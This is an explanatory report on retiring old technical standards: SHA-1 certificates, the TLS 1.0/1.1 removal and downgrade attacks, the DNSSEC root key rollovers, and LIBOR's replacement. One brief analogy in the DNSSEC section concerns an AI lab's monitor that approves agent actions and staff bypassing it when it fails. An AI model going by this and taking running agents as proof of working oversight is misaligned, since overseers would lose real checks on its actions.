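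On 23 February 2017, Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 hash. *The first collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) puts the work at about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, which took roughly 6,500 years of processor time and another 100 years on graphics processors, more than 100,000 times faster than searching at random. CWI (2017) headed its press release "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". The criticism is fair for the many other programs that still relied on SHA-1, but a little harsh on the browser makers, whose cutoffs came at about the right time. Forging a certificate also requires a harder kind of collision than the one in the PDFs.

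The last SHA-1 certificates took much longer to remove. Authorities sign most certificates with intermediate certificates that last for many years, and the 2014 ban did not apply to existing ones. Some intermediate certificates with SHA-1 signatures were still valid in January 2026. All 26 authorities and all four browser makers that voted on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) supported requiring authorities to revoke them by 15 September 2026, fifteen years after the Forum's first recommendation.

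### Payment terminals and old phones

Worldpay, a large payment processor, forgot to renew some of its SHA-1 certificates before the ban on new ones took effect. Markham (2016) raised the problem on Mozilla's public mailing list on 23 February 2016, in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*. Unless Worldpay got nine new certificates within five days, more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working. The terminals could not handle SHA-2, and Worldpay could not replace them in time. In December, it could still have bought certificates valid until the end of 2016 without any special conditions.

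Markham proposed letting Symantec, Worldpay's certificate authority, issue the nine certificates. Symantec would have to add them to a public log, give Mozilla copies so that Firefox could reject them, limit each to 90 days, and have its auditor confirm that it had issued no others. Andrew Ayer objected that an exception would teach companies that "deadlines and deprecations need not be taken seriously". He also said that publishing the nine certificates would not reveal a false certificate that someone had built to collide with one of them. Eric Mill thought Worldpay should buy its customers new terminals instead.

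Richard Barnes of Mozilla replied that all the known attacks depended on the applicant choosing the certificate's contents maliciously, which was unlikely when everyone knew who the applicant was. Random serial numbers would make an attack even harder. Another participant noted that authorities had issued many SHA-1 certificates in the last weeks of 2015 without any of these restrictions, and that these added far more risk than nine more would. Mozilla allowed the exception, but only for its own list of trusted authorities.

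The replies to Ayer were convincing about the risk but did not address the precedent, and within two weeks Symantec was asking about help for other payment processors. In *SHA1 options for payment processors*, Google's representative, Sleevi (2016), refused to consider any exception without public discussion. In the same thread, Markham (2016) ruled out a general exemption and wanted each company to come forward and argue its own case. As on the ARPANET, a company that wanted more time had to admit publicly that it was late. Sleevi also complained that the Worldpay arrangement had favoured Symantec, because other certificate authorities might have had a safer solution that they had no chance to offer.

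Old phones and computers were a larger problem. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages on behalf of other sites, tested its visitors' browsers and found that 1.69 per cent could not handle SHA-2, or roughly 37 million people by SecurityWeek's estimate. Facebook estimated a higher share, 3 to 7 per cent of browsers, according to The Register's *Facebook wants a kinder, gentler end for SHA-1* (2015). The share varied by country, and BuzzFeed reported 5.25 per cent for Yemen and over 6 per cent for China. If sites moved entirely to SHA-2, these people's devices could not open those sites' encrypted pages at all.

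Facebook and Cloudflare asked the Forum to let authorities keep issuing SHA-1 certificates to sites that also offered SHA-2. According to Twitter's *Sunsetting SHA-1*, these certificates would have had more random serial numbers and expired in March 2019. The ban on new certificates went ahead without this change, but Cloudflare's servers detected what each visitor's browser could handle and sent SHA-2 certificates to modern browsers and SHA-1 certificates to old ones. By March 2016, Cloudflare had served SHA-1 certificates more than 500 billion times.

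An entry in Mozilla's bug tracker records that some of these signatures came from a part of the certificate authority Comodo that Firefox no longer trusted. Old devices still trusted it because they had never received the update, so a forgery that exploited those signatures could deceive them but not an up-to-date copy of Firefox. This arrangement serves a stranded group better than making everyone keep accepting the old method, but it depends on being able to tell the groups apart.

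### How a downgrade attack works

After TLS 1.2 arrived, many servers kept TLS 1.0 enabled for old browsers, and browsers kept it for old servers. Someone who controlled the network between a browser and a server, perhaps by running a café's wireless network, could exploit this even when both supported TLS 1.2.

1. The browser sends its opening message, which offers TLS 1.2.
2. The attacker rewrites the message so that it offers only TLS 1.0, or simply blocks it. Some browsers used to respond to a failed connection by trying again with an older version.
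3. The server receives a request for TLS 1.0, as it would from an old browser, and accepts.
4. The browser and the server compare hashes of the messages they have exchanged. If the attacker rewrote a message, the hashes should differ and expose the change. In TLS 1.0 and 1.1, however, this check depends on SHA-1, and Moriarty and Farrell put the work needed to defeat it at 2^77 operations. If the attacker only blocked messages, the hashes match anyway, because the browser really did ask for TLS 1.0.
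5. The connection goes ahead under TLS 1.0, and the attacker uses the flaws in its ciphers to recover something valuable, such as the cookie that keeps the user logged in.

Defeating the hash check would take about 15,000 times as much work as the 2017 collision, so blocking messages was more practical for attackers. Engineers responded by having browsers add a signal when they retry with an older version, so that an up-to-date server can detect that something has gone wrong. TLS 1.3 has a different safeguard for the same purpose, but Chrome had to bypass it for a time, according to Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 81*. Such patches protect a connection only if both sides have them.

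Having TLS 1.2 therefore did not protect people from the attack, which fails only when the browser or the server refuses TLS 1.0. Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* calls removal from browsers the most effective remedy because it protects a browser's users on every site they visit, rather than only the visitors to one server. Servers should also drop old versions. *Modernizing Transport Security* (Benjamin, 2018) cites attacks such as DROWN, in which a server's support for an obsolete version can endanger visitors who never use it.

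### The end of TLS 1.0 and 1.1

The payment card industry set its own deadline first. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card brands founded, writes security rules for businesses that handle card payments. In April 2015 it told them to stop relying on TLS 1.0 and its predecessor, SSL, by 30 June 2016. That December it postponed the deadline by two years. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said that the change was technically simple but that merchants, processors and banks had raised "a lot of business issues" (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). The Council did not want to protect merchants in a way that turned away their customers.

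The PCI Security Standards Council's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) attached conditions to the delay. Payment processors still had to offer TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016, and nobody could build a new system on the old versions. Businesses that had not finished migrating needed a written plan, which assessors could check, for reducing the risk and completing the move. Payment terminals could stay on the old versions even after 2018 if someone had verified that the known attacks did not work on them. The extension left card data exposed for two more years to weaknesses the Council called serious, but the ban on new systems stopped the installed base from growing. The Council kept to the second deadline.

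The payment card industry's rules did not apply to websites that took no payments. On 15 October 2018, less than four months after the card deadline, the four browser makers jointly announced that they would disable TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. Few people were likely to notice, because the old versions accounted for 0.5 per cent of Chrome's encrypted connections, less than 0.36 per cent of Safari's, according to Apple's *Deprecation of Legacy TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Versions*, and under 1 per cent of Edge's, according to Microsoft (2018). About 94 per cent of sites already supported TLS 1.2. *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) acknowledged that Mozilla knew of no specific problem in TLS 1.0 that required immediate action.

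During the notice period, the share of pages Chrome loaded over the old versions fell further, from 0.68 per cent in January 2019 to 0.3 per cent a year later (Thompson, 2020, *Intent to Remove*). In January 2020 Chrome also began to label the affected sites "Not Secure". Yet in March Netcraft found more than 850,000 sites that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1, including bank and government sites. Owners could easily overlook some of these, such as old servers that only redirected visitors to another address and never showed a page where a warning could appear.

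Firefox 74 disabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on 10 March 2020, as the pandemic was closing offices. Google then delayed the next release of Chrome, which was due to do the same. An engineer, mt, pointed out in the Mozilla bug report *Remote pref override to re-enable TLS 1.0* that this left Firefox as the only major browser to have made the change. Some government sites with information about COVID-19 still used the old versions. Mozilla turned both versions back on remotely on 19 March.

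Firefox disabled the old protocol versions again on 30 June, and Chrome and Edge followed with their July releases. Internet Explorer, on which many organisations' older internal systems depended, took much longer. Microsoft's *Plan for change* (2020) first moved the browser's deadline to September 2020, and later updates moved it to spring 2021 at the earliest and finally to 20 September 2022. Even then, users could turn the old versions back on.

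Other browsers also let users keep connecting with the old versions of TLS for a time. When Firefox refused a site, it showed a button that re-enabled the old versions for every site with a single click, as Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020) explains. Someone who clicked it to reach an old office printer would have exposed their connection to their bank to downgrade attacks again. Chrome let users click past its warning until February 2022, when version 98 began refusing to connect at all.

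The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet's standards body, formally deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 only in March 2021, after the main browsers had disabled them by default. Its document, RFC 8996, forbids using these versions or falling back to them, and amends 84 other standards that had referred to them. It accepts that systems unable to run TLS 1.2 will lose contact with those that comply, and leaves operators to weigh that against the risk of keeping the old versions when deciding how quickly to act.

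### The power of gatekeepers

The card industry's rules covered only businesses that handled card payments, and the IETF could not force anyone to follow its advice. Browser makers could influence every public website without knowing who ran it, and they will probably play the same role in the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. For AI protocols, the closest equivalent may be the makers of agents that use MCP, who could have their agents refuse to connect to tool servers with outdated permission rules.

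Unlike the ARPANET's managers, the browser makers had competitors, so they had the same reason to move together as the websites that adopted IPv6. If a tax office's site fails in Firefox and opens in Chrome, many people will conclude that Firefox is broken. Mike West, one of the engineers who approved Chrome's removal of the old versions, mentioned the value of "working in lockstep with other vendors". When Mozilla moved without Google in March 2020, its change lasted only days.

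Critics could also fairly object that no public body had authorised four companies to decide which websites would work. The Forum's voting members are certificate issuers and software makers, so people with old devices had no vote. Site owners had to do most of the work of upgrading. But the browser makers gave years of notice and argued about exceptions in public. They also had a responsibility to their own users, all of whom were at risk while their browsers accepted forgeable signatures. Their decision to wait in 2020 suggests that they considered people who might lose access to something important.

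This is a good argument for removing the old methods, but it does less to justify how the burden was distributed. Cloudflare had shown that a site could serve old devices separately without weakening the protection of new ones, but no rule required sites to do so. Cloudflare included the service in its paid plans, so whether someone in Yemen with an old phone could still open a site depended partly on whether the site's owner had paid for a plan.

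## Replacing the key that secures the Internet's address system, 2017 to 2026

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the Internet's names and addresses, replaced the cryptographic key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS) in October 2018 and again in October 2026. These changes were simpler than retiring an encryption protocol, because the safeguard stayed the same and the machines that used it needed only a new copy of one key. But ICANN had no reliable way to find out who had the new key, whereas browser makers could count the connections that still used an old version of TLS. A network without the new key could lose almost all use of the Internet.

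### What the root key does

The DNS turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most devices leave this work to a *resolver*, a server that their Internet provider usually runs. A resolver with no stored answers first queries the servers at the top of the system, called the root, which direct it to the servers for .com. Those direct it to the servers for example.com, which supply the address. An attacker who can forge any of these servers' answers can send visitors to a machine of the attacker's choice.

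DNSSEC, a set of DNS extensions that has covered the root since 2010, lets resolvers detect forgeries. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a chain in which each level signs a hash of the key used by the level below. The root signs a hash of .com's key, .com signs a hash of example.com's key, and example.com signs its own addresses. A *validating resolver* checks these signatures. It has to start from a key it accepts without proof, which is the public half of the root key. ICANN keeps the private half in special hardware and uses it at formal ceremonies, usually four times a year.

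If a signature is wrong, a validating resolver returns an error instead of an address. A resolver with an outdated root key rejects every signature. As Geoff Huston explains in APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), it then cannot look up any name, whether or not the name's owner uses DNSSEC. Resolvers that do not validate ignore the signatures, so a change of key puts only the networks that adopted the safeguard at risk.

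Most resolvers can adopt a new root key automatically, using the method in RFC 5011. ICANN publishes the new key next to the old one and signs both with the old key, so a resolver that trusts the old key can verify the new one. The resolver trusts the new key only after it has found it there consistently for 30 days, which prevents someone who has stolen the old key from immediately installing one of their own. ICANN can then begin signing with the new key. Some months later it publishes the old key marked as revoked, and resolvers stop trusting it.

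This works only if a resolver runs long enough and can save its record of the new key. Müller and colleagues point out that RFC 5011 dates from 2007, before the widespread use of virtual machines and containers, which often start from a stored image. A container that restarts from the same image every week would never reach 30 days. Some home routers contain resolvers and rarely get updates, and in 2019 one popular resolver program, PowerDNS, did not support the method. In such cases the new key has to come with a software update, or an administrator has to install it.

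| Step | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| New key published in the root | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Date planned for the switch | 11 October 2017 | 11 October 2026 |
| Actual switch | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Old key revoked | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Old key removed from the root | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

In each change, the old and new keys coexisted for months, but signing moved from one to the other on a single day. Resolvers may store the root's list of keys for up to 48 hours, so failures could appear up to two days after the switch.

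### Why the first change waited a year

Before the first change, some of those involved feared that up to 13 per cent of Internet users could be unable to look up names. A new protocol seemed likely to give a better estimate. Resolvers that supported it regularly sent the root servers a query containing the identifiers of the keys they trusted. A query beginning "_ta-4a5c" meant that the resolver trusted only the old key, and "_ta-4a5c-4f66" meant that it trusted both. In September 2017, 6 to 8 per cent of the resolvers that reported trusted only the old key. On 27 September, two weeks before the planned date, ICANN halted the change.

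The signals were hard to interpret. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that they came from a fairly small group of resolvers, and that some listed keys that the root had never used. Others were inconsistent, reporting the new key at one moment and only the old one at another. This can happen when several resolvers share one public address, because their signals then appear to come from a single source.

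More resolvers began reporting over the next few months, and the share with only the old key rose to 20 per cent. It had fallen to 5 per cent two days before the change went ahead, hardly better than the figure that had stopped it in 2017. At the end of October 2018, more than two weeks after the switch, 4 per cent of sources still reported that they did not trust the new key. A validating resolver without the new key could not have answered anyone's queries, so presumably most of these sources had few users or were reporting wrongly.

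ICANN had spent the year investigating. Researchers worked out which resolvers were sending the worrying signals and estimated that few people relied on those resolvers. Engineers contacted software developers who had left the new key out of their programs, and operators who seemed not to have installed it. Huston thought far more users would probably have lost service without this campaign. The signals were a poor forecast, but they gave ICANN good reason to investigate. Waiting was fairly safe because the old key still worked and nobody was known to have broken it. A year's delay would be much harder to defend if the safeguard were already failing.

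### What happened in October 2018

ICANN called the change "an overwhelming success" and found no significant outages. Huston's more detailed figures come from APNIC, the registry where he works, which runs online advertisements that test viewers' resolvers about five million times a day. A script in the advertisement tells the browser to fetch invisible images from test domain names, one of which has a deliberately invalid signature. If the browser fetches an image from a correctly signed name but not from this one, all of the user's resolvers probably validate signatures.

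People whose resolvers failed could not load advertisements either, so they disappeared from the data. Huston therefore looked for networks where the number of validating users had suddenly dropped by at least a third. He found 35, and estimated from them that 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the world's Internet users had been affected. The planners had recommended reversing the change if at least 0.5 per cent of users were having problems after 72 hours. The best-known failure was at the Irish provider Eir, where fewer than half the usual number of advertisements loaded on 13 October. Huston could not confirm that the key change had caused every drop, but the timing was consistent with it.

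The networks recovered in different ways, as three of them show. The figures are the numbers of users APNIC saw before, during and after the change.

| Network | All users seen | Users with validation |
|---|---|---|
| PERN, Pakistan | 1,553 → 388 → 1,393 | 606 → 178 → 540 |
| Rede Nacional de Ensino e Pesquisa, Brazil | 1,062 → 94 → 991 | 326 → 37 → 277 |
| Coqui-NET, Puerto Rico | 1,789 → 1,673 → 1,988 | 1,647 → 276 → 33 |

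The Pakistani and Brazilian networks lost most of their users for a time. When the users came back, validation was almost as common as before, probably because the networks' engineers had installed the new key. Coqui-NET lost hardly anyone, but the share of its users with validation fell from 92 per cent to 2 per cent, apparently because it had turned validation off. Two other networks, in Tunisia and India, seem to have done the same, and none of the three had turned it back on by 17 October. Coqui-NET did better than the Pakistani and Brazilian networks if only outages are counted, but its customers ended up with less protection.

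This would also not have shown up in a worldwide average. The share of all users with validation rose from about 14 to 15 per cent over the same period, because gains elsewhere outweighed the losses.

### The second change

ICANN had intended to replace the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted the signing ceremonies in 2021. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but never used it, because the manufacturer no longer supported the hardware that held it. The next key, generated in April 2024 on equipment from a different supplier, appeared in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to take over.

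Most of the resolvers that send signals began to trust the new key as soon as the 30 days were up. By July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the resolvers sending signals had it, and the adoption curve closely matched that of the first change. In ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), Roy Arends still told administrators to check their machines by hand instead of assuming that the automatic update had worked. For example, a resolver without permission to write to its storage directory could not save the new key.

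The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, reported no known major disruption but a few isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, which left email stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. Müller and colleagues had worried about this sort of equipment seven years earlier.

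### Who was missing from the 95 per cent

The 95 per cent is a share of only the resolvers that send signals. Many of the others run older software and are probably less likely to have the new key. Suppose 800 of 1,000 validating resolvers send signals. If 96 per cent of the 800 have the new key but only half of the other 200 do, the published figure will be 96 per cent and the true one about 87 per cent. Of the 132 resolvers that will fail, 100 send no signals and so are not counted.

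The number of resolvers is also a poor guide to the number of users. Huston notes in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) that some resolvers serve millions of users, while the one on his laptop serves only him. He tried to measure users directly with APNIC's advertisements, this time using domain names that test whether a resolver trusts a particular key. A resolver that supports the test returns an address if it trusts the key and an error if it does not. A second kind of name reverses these responses.

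This test can wrongly indicate that a user's main resolver has the new key. Many devices have more than one resolver, and if the first returns an error, the device queries the next one, which may not recognise the test and may simply return the address. In April 2026 only about 17 per cent of users behind validating resolvers appeared to trust the new key. After Huston added another query as a check, the figure fell to 12 per cent, while 7 per cent appeared not to trust it and others gave contradictory results. He thought the extra query had caused some browsers to drop out of the test. He estimated that 35 per cent of the world's Internet users were behind validating resolvers, but concluded that "we just don't know" whether those resolvers had the new key.

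The same test had been misleading in a different way in 2018. Just before that change, 96 per cent of the users whose resolvers supported the test had the new key. But the test was so new that only about 3 per cent of users behind validating resolvers had one that supported it. The administrators of those resolvers installed the latest software promptly, so they were the least likely to have missed a change of key.

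The published 95 per cent figure could not rule out that 3 per cent of the users behind validating resolvers depended entirely on resolvers without the new key. That would have been about 1 per cent of the world's Internet users (3 per cent of 35 per cent), twice the level at which the planners of the first change would have reversed that change.

A large mobile operator runs only a few of the world's resolvers, but a mistake there could cut off more people than mistakes at many small providers. If time is short, it makes sense to start with the few organisations that have the most users and confirm with each that the new key is in place. In 1983 the ARPANET's managers had a list of every host and could have each one tested weekly, but nobody has such a list of the world's resolvers.

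### Service without the safeguard

Coqui-NET may have had another reason to turn validation off in 2018, but doing so is the obvious quick fix for a resolver without the new key. An engineer can restore every customer's Internet access by changing one setting, without working out why the key is missing. Customers notice an outage within seconds, but they are unlikely to notice that the resolver has stopped checking signatures unless an attacker takes advantage of it.

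Turning off validation during an outage may be the right decision, since people need to reach hospitals and banks, and most of them will not encounter a forged address that day. But if nobody turns it back on, customers remain unprotected for an unknown period, while their provider may consider the problem solved. The 2018 threshold for reversing the key change concerned users who had been "negatively impacted", and a count of outages would have missed these customers.

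ICANN cannot make a provider validate signatures, but it could ask for measurements of validation on each network before and after a change, and contact the networks where validation stops. APNIC's method for measuring validation is much more reliable than its test for the new key, because it compares how users' resolvers treat valid and invalid signatures and does not require them to support a special query. The same precaution would suit any safeguard that halts work when it fails. If an AI lab's agents may not act until a monitor has approved each action, and a faulty new monitor approves nothing, staff will be tempted to bypass it. The lab therefore could not conclude that the monitor was running just because the agents were working again.

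### Removing the old key

The second change is not finished. Resolvers still trust the old key, although it no longer signs anything, and ICANN is due to revoke it on 11 January 2027. Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) reports that after the revocation in the first change, a group of machines began requesting the root's keys repeatedly, although everyone involved had expected revocation to be uneventful. By 21 March 2019 the root servers run by Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records, were receiving 1.15 billion such queries a day, which was 75 times the level before the switch and nearly 7 per cent of all their traffic. The root servers coped, but ICANN and Verisign have good reason to watch closely in January.

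Some resolvers never stop trusting an old key. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of those sending signals still had the key from 2010, seven years after its revocation. This does little harm, because ICANN deleted its copies of the private half in 2019, and nobody can make new signatures without it unless they break the key. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, plans to begin deleting the 2017 key on 29 April 2027, according to its published schedule, *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The owner of a cryptographic key can therefore complete its removal even if some users never update.

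ICANN plans to generate the next key a day later. It will use the ECDSA signature method instead of RSA. The present key is due to leave service in 2029. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets out a three-year cycle, meant to keep software and procedures ready for change without making the work too frequent. After the first change, Huston saw a case for replacing the key every year, mainly to push operators towards tools that update it automatically, though he thought frequent changes achieved little in themselves. The eight years between the first two changes were long enough that many administrators had never seen one.

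## LIBOR: retiring a benchmark written into millions of contracts

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another without collateral. Lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives, and regulators took more than a decade to retire it. Unlike a new DNS key, which an engineer can install without asking anyone, a new interest rate changes what a borrower owes. Most LIBOR contracts could therefore change only if both sides agreed, and some needed the consent of every investor who held part of the debt.

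### How LIBOR worked and why it lost credibility

Each business day, a panel of banks estimated the interest rate at which they could borrow in each currency and for each loan period, or *tenor*. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. In 2012, LIBOR covered ten currencies and 15 tenors, making 150 rates. A company might borrow at "three-month LIBOR plus 2 per cent", and its interest would rise and fall with the published figure.

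The banks' answers were matters of judgement, and HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) describes two incentives to distort them. A high answer could suggest that other lenders distrusted the bank, which was dangerous in a financial crisis. Banks also held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, so their traders could profit from moving the rate slightly. In June 2012 the UK regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million for distorting its answers for both reasons. US authorities fined it another $360 million, including $200 million from the derivatives regulator (CFTC, 2012).

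Even honest banks had little data on which to base their submissions, because they had largely stopped making the kind of loan that LIBOR was supposed to measure. *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017) gives an extreme example in which about a dozen banks had to submit a rate for one currency and tenor every business day of 2016, but made only fifteen loans of qualifying size between them that year.

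The Wheatley Review put the value of the contracts that depended on these answers at $300 trillion or more, and the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) estimates it at $400 trillion. Dollar LIBOR alone accounted for about $200 trillion, ten times the annual output of the US economy, according to ARRC (2023), the closing report of the committee that the Federal Reserve set up to find a replacement. These figures are the sums on which the parties calculated interest, and the payments were far smaller.

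Martin Wheatley, who led the 2012 review, decided to reform LIBOR rather than replace it. He thought that a rapid move to another benchmark would risk financial instability and a flood of lawsuits, and he noticed that firms were using LIBOR as much as ever despite the scandal. The reforms brought in proper supervision and eventually cut the number of rates to 35, but they could not bring back the interbank lending that LIBOR was meant to measure. Wheatley's caution was reasonable, since no replacement was ready. Firms did more harm by signing LIBOR contracts for years without settling what would happen if it ended, although the review had told them to check that their contracts covered this.

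### Setting a date

In a July 2017 speech, Andrew Bailey, Wheatley's successor at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), revealed that the FCA had spent years persuading banks to stay on the LIBOR panels. The banks now broadly supported continuing until the end of 2021, and after that the FCA would neither persuade nor compel them to stay. The administrator could still keep publishing LIBOR if enough banks were willing to stay, but nobody could count on that.

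Until then, most firms had seen the search for a replacement as insurance against an unlikely event. The ARRC credits the speech with convincing many of them that LIBOR would end. Bailey had found that firms mostly used LIBOR because others did and because contracts based on the alternatives were harder to trade. This is the network effect that produces excess inertia. He pointed to Switzerland, where everyone had known for some time that a rate called TOIS would disappear, but serious work on replacing it began only after the authorities agreed a date.

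He chose 2021 because most of the banks thought they needed four or five years. European law would not have let the FCA compel them for that long, so a voluntary agreement allowed more time than compulsion could have.

The regulator's notice of 5 March 2021 announced end dates for all 35 rates (FCA, 2021). Most of dollar LIBOR got an extra eighteen months, but US regulators had already told banks to stop using it in new contracts after 2021, so the extension mainly gave old contracts time to expire. The FCA later ordered "synthetic" versions of nine rates, which the administrator calculated from a formula after the banks had stopped submitting. The dates below come from the notice and the FCA's later account of the wind-down.

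| LIBOR rates | Last bank submissions | End of synthetic version |
|---|---|---|
| All euro and Swiss franc; 1-week and 2-month dollar; four sterling and four yen | 31 December 2021 | None published |
| 1-, 3- and 6-month yen | 31 December 2021 | 30 December 2022 |
| 1- and 6-month sterling | 31 December 2021 | End of March 2023 |
| 3-month sterling | 31 December 2021 | 28 March 2024 |
| Overnight and 12-month dollar | 30 June 2023 | None published |
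| 1-, 3- and 6-month dollar | 30 June 2023 | 30 September 2024 |

### Fallback clauses that did not work

Many contracts already had a *fallback clause*, which states what rate applies if the usual one is unavailable, but these clauses were written for interruptions of a few days. Derivatives contracts required the parties to ask several banks for quotes, which the banks were unlikely to give, and did not specify what to do if fewer than two replied. Many business loans would have switched to a rate well above LIBOR. Floating-rate notes, which are bonds whose interest is supposed to follow the market, would have stayed at the last published LIBOR until they matured. Mortgages usually let the lender choose a new rate but did not state whether the margin added to it should change.

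The ARRC proposed *hardwiring* the fallback, which means naming the replacement rate in the contract. At first it also offered a version for business loans that let the parties agree on a new rate when one was needed. It withdrew that version in 2020 because negotiating thousands of loans at once would have been very difficult.

SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, replaced LIBOR in dollar contracts. It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt, based on actual transactions in a busy market. SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR because the lender holds collateral and gets the money back the next day, so replacing LIBOR with SOFR alone would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. To prevent this, the new clauses added a *spread adjustment*, a fixed amount that accounts for the past difference between the two rates. Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement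 on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021) explains that the March notice fixed the spread for every LIBOR rate, so the parties to a dollar contract knew theirs more than two years before they needed it.

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2 per cent. On LIBOR's last day, the three-month rate is 5.30 per cent and three-month SOFR is 5.00 per cent. The U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)* gives the spread adjustment for three-month dollar LIBOR as 0.26161 per cent.

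| | Benchmark | Spread | Margin | Total | Interest for one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old contract | 5.30% | – | 2% | 7.30% | $182,500 |
| SOFR without a spread | 5.00% | – | 2% | 7.00% | $175,000 |
| SOFR with the spread | 5.00% | 0.26161% | 2% | 7.26161% | $181,540 |

The spread reduces the lender's loss from the change of benchmark from $7,500 a quarter to $960. But if LIBOR had risen to a full percentage point above SOFR, as it might have in a banking crisis, the lender would get about $18,500 a quarter less than under the old contract. Bailey didn't think this was bad for borrowers, since he could not see why a company should pay more interest because banks had become riskier.

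For consumer loans, Congress smoothed out the small jump on the first day. The spread starts at the actual gap between the two rates and moves in a straight line to the fixed figure over a year. For a mortgage at the rates in this example, the spread would be 0.30 per cent at the start, about 0.28 after six months and 0.26 after twelve.

### One signature for thousands of contracts

Derivatives contracts usually take their terms from a booklet of standard definitions published by ISDA, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. Changing the booklet gave every new contract a better fallback, but old contracts kept the definitions that applied when the parties signed. To update those contracts, a large bank would have had to renegotiate with thousands of counterparties.

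ISDA (2020) addressed this with the IBOR Fallbacks Protocol, which opened on 23 October 2020 and took effect on 25 January 2021. Joining was voluntary, and a firm joined by sending ISDA one standard letter. The letter amended the firm's existing contracts with every other firm that joined, whether earlier or later. Contracts with firms that had not joined stayed the same, as ISDA's board had made clear beforehand.

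*Countdown to New Fallbacks* (O'Malia, 2021) reported more than 5,900 signatories to the protocol on 14 January 2021. Eleven days later there were over 12,000, according to Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective*. Mayer Brown's note on the March notice, *FCA Announcement Helps LIBOR Transition for Derivatives to Pick Up Speed*, gives over 13,500. With *n* signatories there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 13,500 letters covered about 91 million possible pairs of firms. Most of those pairs had no contracts with each other, but those that did avoided a separate negotiation.

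The Protocol also removed most of the risk of going first. In the six-lab example, a lab that switched alone lost 4. By contrast, when a firm signed the Protocol early, its contracts with firms that had not signed stayed the same, and even its amended contracts kept using LIBOR until LIBOR ended. Firms could therefore agree at different times and still switch together. Even so, about half of the firms that had joined by 25 January did so in the last eleven days, although the Protocol had no closing date.

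### Contracts that nobody could amend

A voluntary protocol could not help with bonds, because US law generally requires every noteholder's consent to change the interest rate on a floating-rate note. Any holder who expected to profit from the broken clause could refuse. If market rates fell, for example, a note stuck at the last LIBOR would pay more than the market rate.

Congress dealt with these contracts in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of March 2022. The Act first strikes out any clause that tells someone to poll banks, or that replaces LIBOR with an earlier LIBOR figure. What happens next depends on the rest of the contract:

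- If it names a usable replacement, such as a bank's prime rate, the Act leaves it alone.
- If it gives someone the authority to choose, that person may pick the official replacement, which also applies if they fail to choose in time.
- If it does neither, the official replacement applies automatically.

The Federal Reserve Board (2022) then named the official replacements, all versions of SOFR. The Act declares them a "commercially substantial equivalent" to LIBOR, and under the U.S. Code nobody can sue or cancel a contract because of the switch. Congress had in effect rewritten private agreements without the parties' consent. Noteholders who expected a high fixed rate lost out, but they would have been profiting from a clause meant for a brief interruption. The parties could still opt out by written agreement.

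The wording had undergone some testing before it reached Congress. The ARRC drafted fallback clauses after consulting borrowers, lenders and investors, then turned them into a model law, which New York adopted in 2021. Federal statutes also referred to LIBOR, so the Act amended a section of education law as well as setting rules for private contracts.

### Keeping the name and changing the formula

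The FCA used a different method for contracts that were unlikely to change in time. It compelled LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing a few of the rates, but calculate them from a replacement rate plus the spread that ISDA used. A contract could therefore keep referring to three-month sterling LIBOR without amendment.

This is a *synthetic continuation*, an old measure that keeps its name but takes its values from the new one. The obvious danger is that a convenient stopgap removes the urgency of moving, as network address translation did for IPv6. To limit this risk, the FCA stated openly that the synthetic rates no longer represented the market LIBOR was meant to measure, banned regulated firms from using them in new contracts, and gave each rate an end date. By the time synthetic dollar LIBOR began in July 2023, clearing houses had converted their contracts and most other dollar derivatives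 were switching through the Protocol, according to FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*.

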